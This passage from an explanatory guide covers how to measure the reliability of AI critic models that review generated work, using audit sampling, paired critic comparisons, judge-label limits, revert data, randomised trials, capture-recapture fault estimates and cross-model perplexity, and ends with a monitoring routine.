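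where *a* is the generator's accuracy. To estimate *a*, the team also has to audit some rejected outputs. Suppose the critic accepts 850 of 1,000 outputs, and 60% of the 150 it rejects are wrong. It has then rejected 90 wrong outputs and, at an error rate of 3%, accepted about 26, so *f* is about 22%. But the uncertainty in the 3% alone means that *f* could be anywhere from 9% to 38%.

Comparing two critics through separate audits therefore takes a lot of expert checking. Telling an error rate of 3% from one of 2% would require checking about 3,800 accepted outputs per critic. Running both critics on the same outputs requires much less checking, because experts can check only the outputs on which the critics disagree, as the rest add nothing to the difference between the critics.

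Suppose both critics review 1,000 outputs. The same-family critic accepts 60 that the cross-family critic rejects, and 15 of those are wrong. The cross-family critic accepts 50 that the same-family critic rejects, and 5 of those are wrong. The cross-family critic therefore accepts 10 fewer wrong outputs and the same number of right ones, and experts had to check only the 110 disagreements to find this out. The random audit is still necessary because the disagreements don't include errors that both critics accept.

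### How many expert labels a judge can save

A team might try to rely less on experts by having another model, the judge, label most of the audit sample. Usually, the judge marks many outputs and experts mark a few of the same ones. The team then corrects the judge's overall figure by the average difference between the judge's marks and the experts' on the shared outputs. If the judge marks 90% of 10,000 outputs as right, but its rate is 5 points higher than the experts' on the 200 outputs that both marked, the corrected estimate is 85%.

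Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts', the judge can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

When the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The factor is then at most two, so adding the judge's marks to 200 expert labels gives an estimate no more precise than 400 expert labels would give alone, however many outputs the judge marks.

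The proof assumes right-or-wrong marks, a method that gives the correct answer on average, and outputs drawn uniformly at random. The savings can be larger if judging is much easier than doing the task or the judge is much stronger than the model it evaluates. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs may also help somewhat. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with right-or-wrong marks, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

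The limit on how many expert labels a judge can save is hard to avoid when auditing accepted outputs. If 97% of those outputs are right, a judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 97% of them to have any chance of saving over half the labels. The original critic's verdicts can't save any labels, because it accepted every output in the sample.

### Waiting for errors to surface

Some errors surface later, when users report a bug or a team undoes a merged change. These outcomes are easy to collect and reflect real consequences, but they arrive slowly. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) examined 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and found 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the rate of fixes, they estimate that maintainers will fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs present at the start within five years. A team that waited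 18 months would therefore see fewer than half of those.

Many real bugs may never appear in such records. Paina and colleagues asked ten models to find bugs in the same projects. At most 8.1% of a model's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but a panel of four models judged about 85% of a sample of the findings to be real bugs. All four had also taken part in the search, so the panel wasn't independent of the models it judged. A person who checked some of the panel's clear verdicts agreed with 93% of them. Judging a critic only by later fixes would give it no credit for most of the real bugs it found.

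Revert rates can also fail to reflect extra work and delays before a change goes live. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that teams reverted AI-written code less often than human-written code, but the AI-written code needed 1.24 times as many rounds of review and took 1.19 times as long to merge.

Comparing critics by revert rate is misleading if they review different kinds of work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a system that has reviewed over 535,000 code changes using a language model, a risk score and other checks. Its changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. However, the system is designed to select low-risk changes, which would probably have caused fewer problems with any reviewer.

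### Assigning tasks at random

Random assignment solves this selection problem. The team randomly assigns each incoming task to a same-family or a cross-family critic, with the same budget and instructions for both. The two groups of tasks will then be similar on average, so a difference in results comes from the choice of critic. To separate the effect of the critic's family from that of its ability, the team would also have to vary the generator, as in the crossed design described earlier.

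Three outcomes matter most:

- Final quality, as judged by experts who don't know which critic reviewed the work.
- The time people spend on the review, including time spent on false alarms.
- The total cost, including model calls and any extra revisions by the generator.

A cross-family critic that makes more comments could slow reviewers down, even if most of the comments are right. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar delay in randomised trials at Meta of a tool that suggests code to fix the problems reviewers raise. Reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the suggestions, because they stopped to check them. In a second trial, the tool collapsed the suggestions for reviewers but still showed them to whoever wrote the code, and the slowdown disappeared.

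Suppose the cross-family critic makes 120 more comments per 100 tasks, each comment takes two minutes to deal with, and the final work contains four fewer errors. The team has spent four extra hours, or one hour per error avoided. That is worthwhile for a billing system but may not be for an internal draft.

The main drawback is the number of tasks required. Detecting a fall in the share of faulty final outputs from 10% to 5% takes about 430 tasks per group, and a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200. Time and cost are easier to measure because software can record them for every task. The team should keep each task in its assigned group even if the critic fails to respond. If tasks in one project build on each other, the team should assign whole projects to groups rather than individual tasks.

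### Estimating how many faults remain

Capture and recapture is a method of estimating a total from two incomplete searches. Biologists use it to count animals, and software teams have used it to count faults. If two critics search the same work independently, the estimate is

total faults = faults found by the first × faults found by the second / faults found by both

Suppose a program has 40 faults and each of two critics finds 20. If they search independently, about 10 faults will appear on both lists, and the estimated total is 20 × 20/10 = 40, which is correct. If they tend to miss the same faults, 16 might appear on both lists, and the estimate falls to 20 × 20/16 = 25. Together, the critics have found 24 different faults, so the team would think one was left when there are really 16.

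When each critic finds half of the faults, the estimated total equals the true total divided by 1 + phi, where phi is the correlation between the critics' hits and misses. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between reviewers on planted errors. With 40 faults, the estimate would be about 33 at a correlation of 0.2 and about 26 at 0.54.

PROBE shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail across models. GPT-5.6 Luna searched the projects nine times. Other models, most from other developers, found 87% of the maintainer-fixed bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it never found. Choosing bugs of the same types at random would have given 12–17%. Some of this agreement must come from certain bugs being easier to spot, but that lowers the estimate just as shared training does.

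*Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper, calculates that two tools that each catch 55% of errors would together catch about 80%, assuming their misses are independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would catch only 67%.

When the critics tend to find the same faults, the capture-recapture estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for the total number of faults. The team has to remove false alarms from both lists first, because they can push the estimate too high. Switching to a cross-family critic can also raise the estimate, even if the work hasn't changed, because the two lists overlap less.

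### Using one model's surprise at another's answer

Experts can't check everything, so a warning sign that doesn't need labels would help. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses the perplexity of the generator's answer under a second model. The second model reads the question and answer once, without generating any text, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. Perplexity rises as these probabilities fall. A single-token answer has a perplexity of 100 if its probability is 0.01, and about 1.1 if its probability is 0.9. High perplexity is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

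AUROC measures how well this works. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), and on trivia questions with supporting text, the generator's own uncertainty did better for several model pairs.

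The signal can detect a mistake the generator makes confidently, provided the second model hasn't learned the same mistake. With OLMo 7B as the generator and Llama 3 8B as the second model, average perplexity on MMLU was about nine times higher when only the generator was wrong than in the other cases. But if both models have learned the same wrong date, the second model gives that date a high probability, and its perplexity is as low as for a right answer. The signal therefore misses the errors that a critic is most likely to pass.

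Pairing Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B gave an AUROC of 0.42 on the trivia questions with supporting text, slightly worse than guessing, while the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Although the two models come from different developers, Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to the models' similar knowledge gaps or nearly equal accuracy.

On MMLU, pairs of similar size from different families gave some of the best results, which suggests that different training helps. But all the same-family pairs combined a small model with a larger one, so the study can't separate the effect of family from the effect of a size difference. The signal also requires token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide, and it can give a correct answer a worse score because the wording is unfamiliar. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked much better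 on GSM8K (0.90), but it takes more compute.

High perplexity is a good reason to send an output to an expert, but the random audit should still sample from all outputs, including those with low perplexity.

### A monitoring routine

A team can combine these methods so that the cheap ones run all the time and experts concentrate on what the models can't settle.

1. Log the exact model versions, prompts and settings behind every output and verdict, along with the cost, the reviewer's time and any failed calls.
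2. Run the current critic and the best alternative from the other group (same-family or cross-family) on a sample of the same outputs. Have experts check the disagreements.
3. Each month, have experts check a fixed number of randomly chosen accepted outputs and a smaller number of rejected ones. With 50 accepted outputs a month, the team reaches 200 in four months.
4. Keep a private set of work with planted faults and clean copies. Add natural errors from the audits, and retire old items that every critic catches.
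5. Before a major change of critic, assign tasks at random to the old and new critics for long enough to detect a difference that would matter.
6. Link later bug reports and reverts to the critic that passed the work, and compare them only for similar tasks.
7. Decide in advance what would make the team restore human review. Meta, for example, lets certain automated sources of code changes skip human review only after a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections.

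The team should repeat the planted-fault test and the comparison of disagreements after every update to the generator or the critic, ideally before using the updated model on real work. It should also start a new count for the random audit, because 200 checked outputs from the old pair provide little evidence about the new one. A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the team should also run the planted-fault test on a regular schedule.
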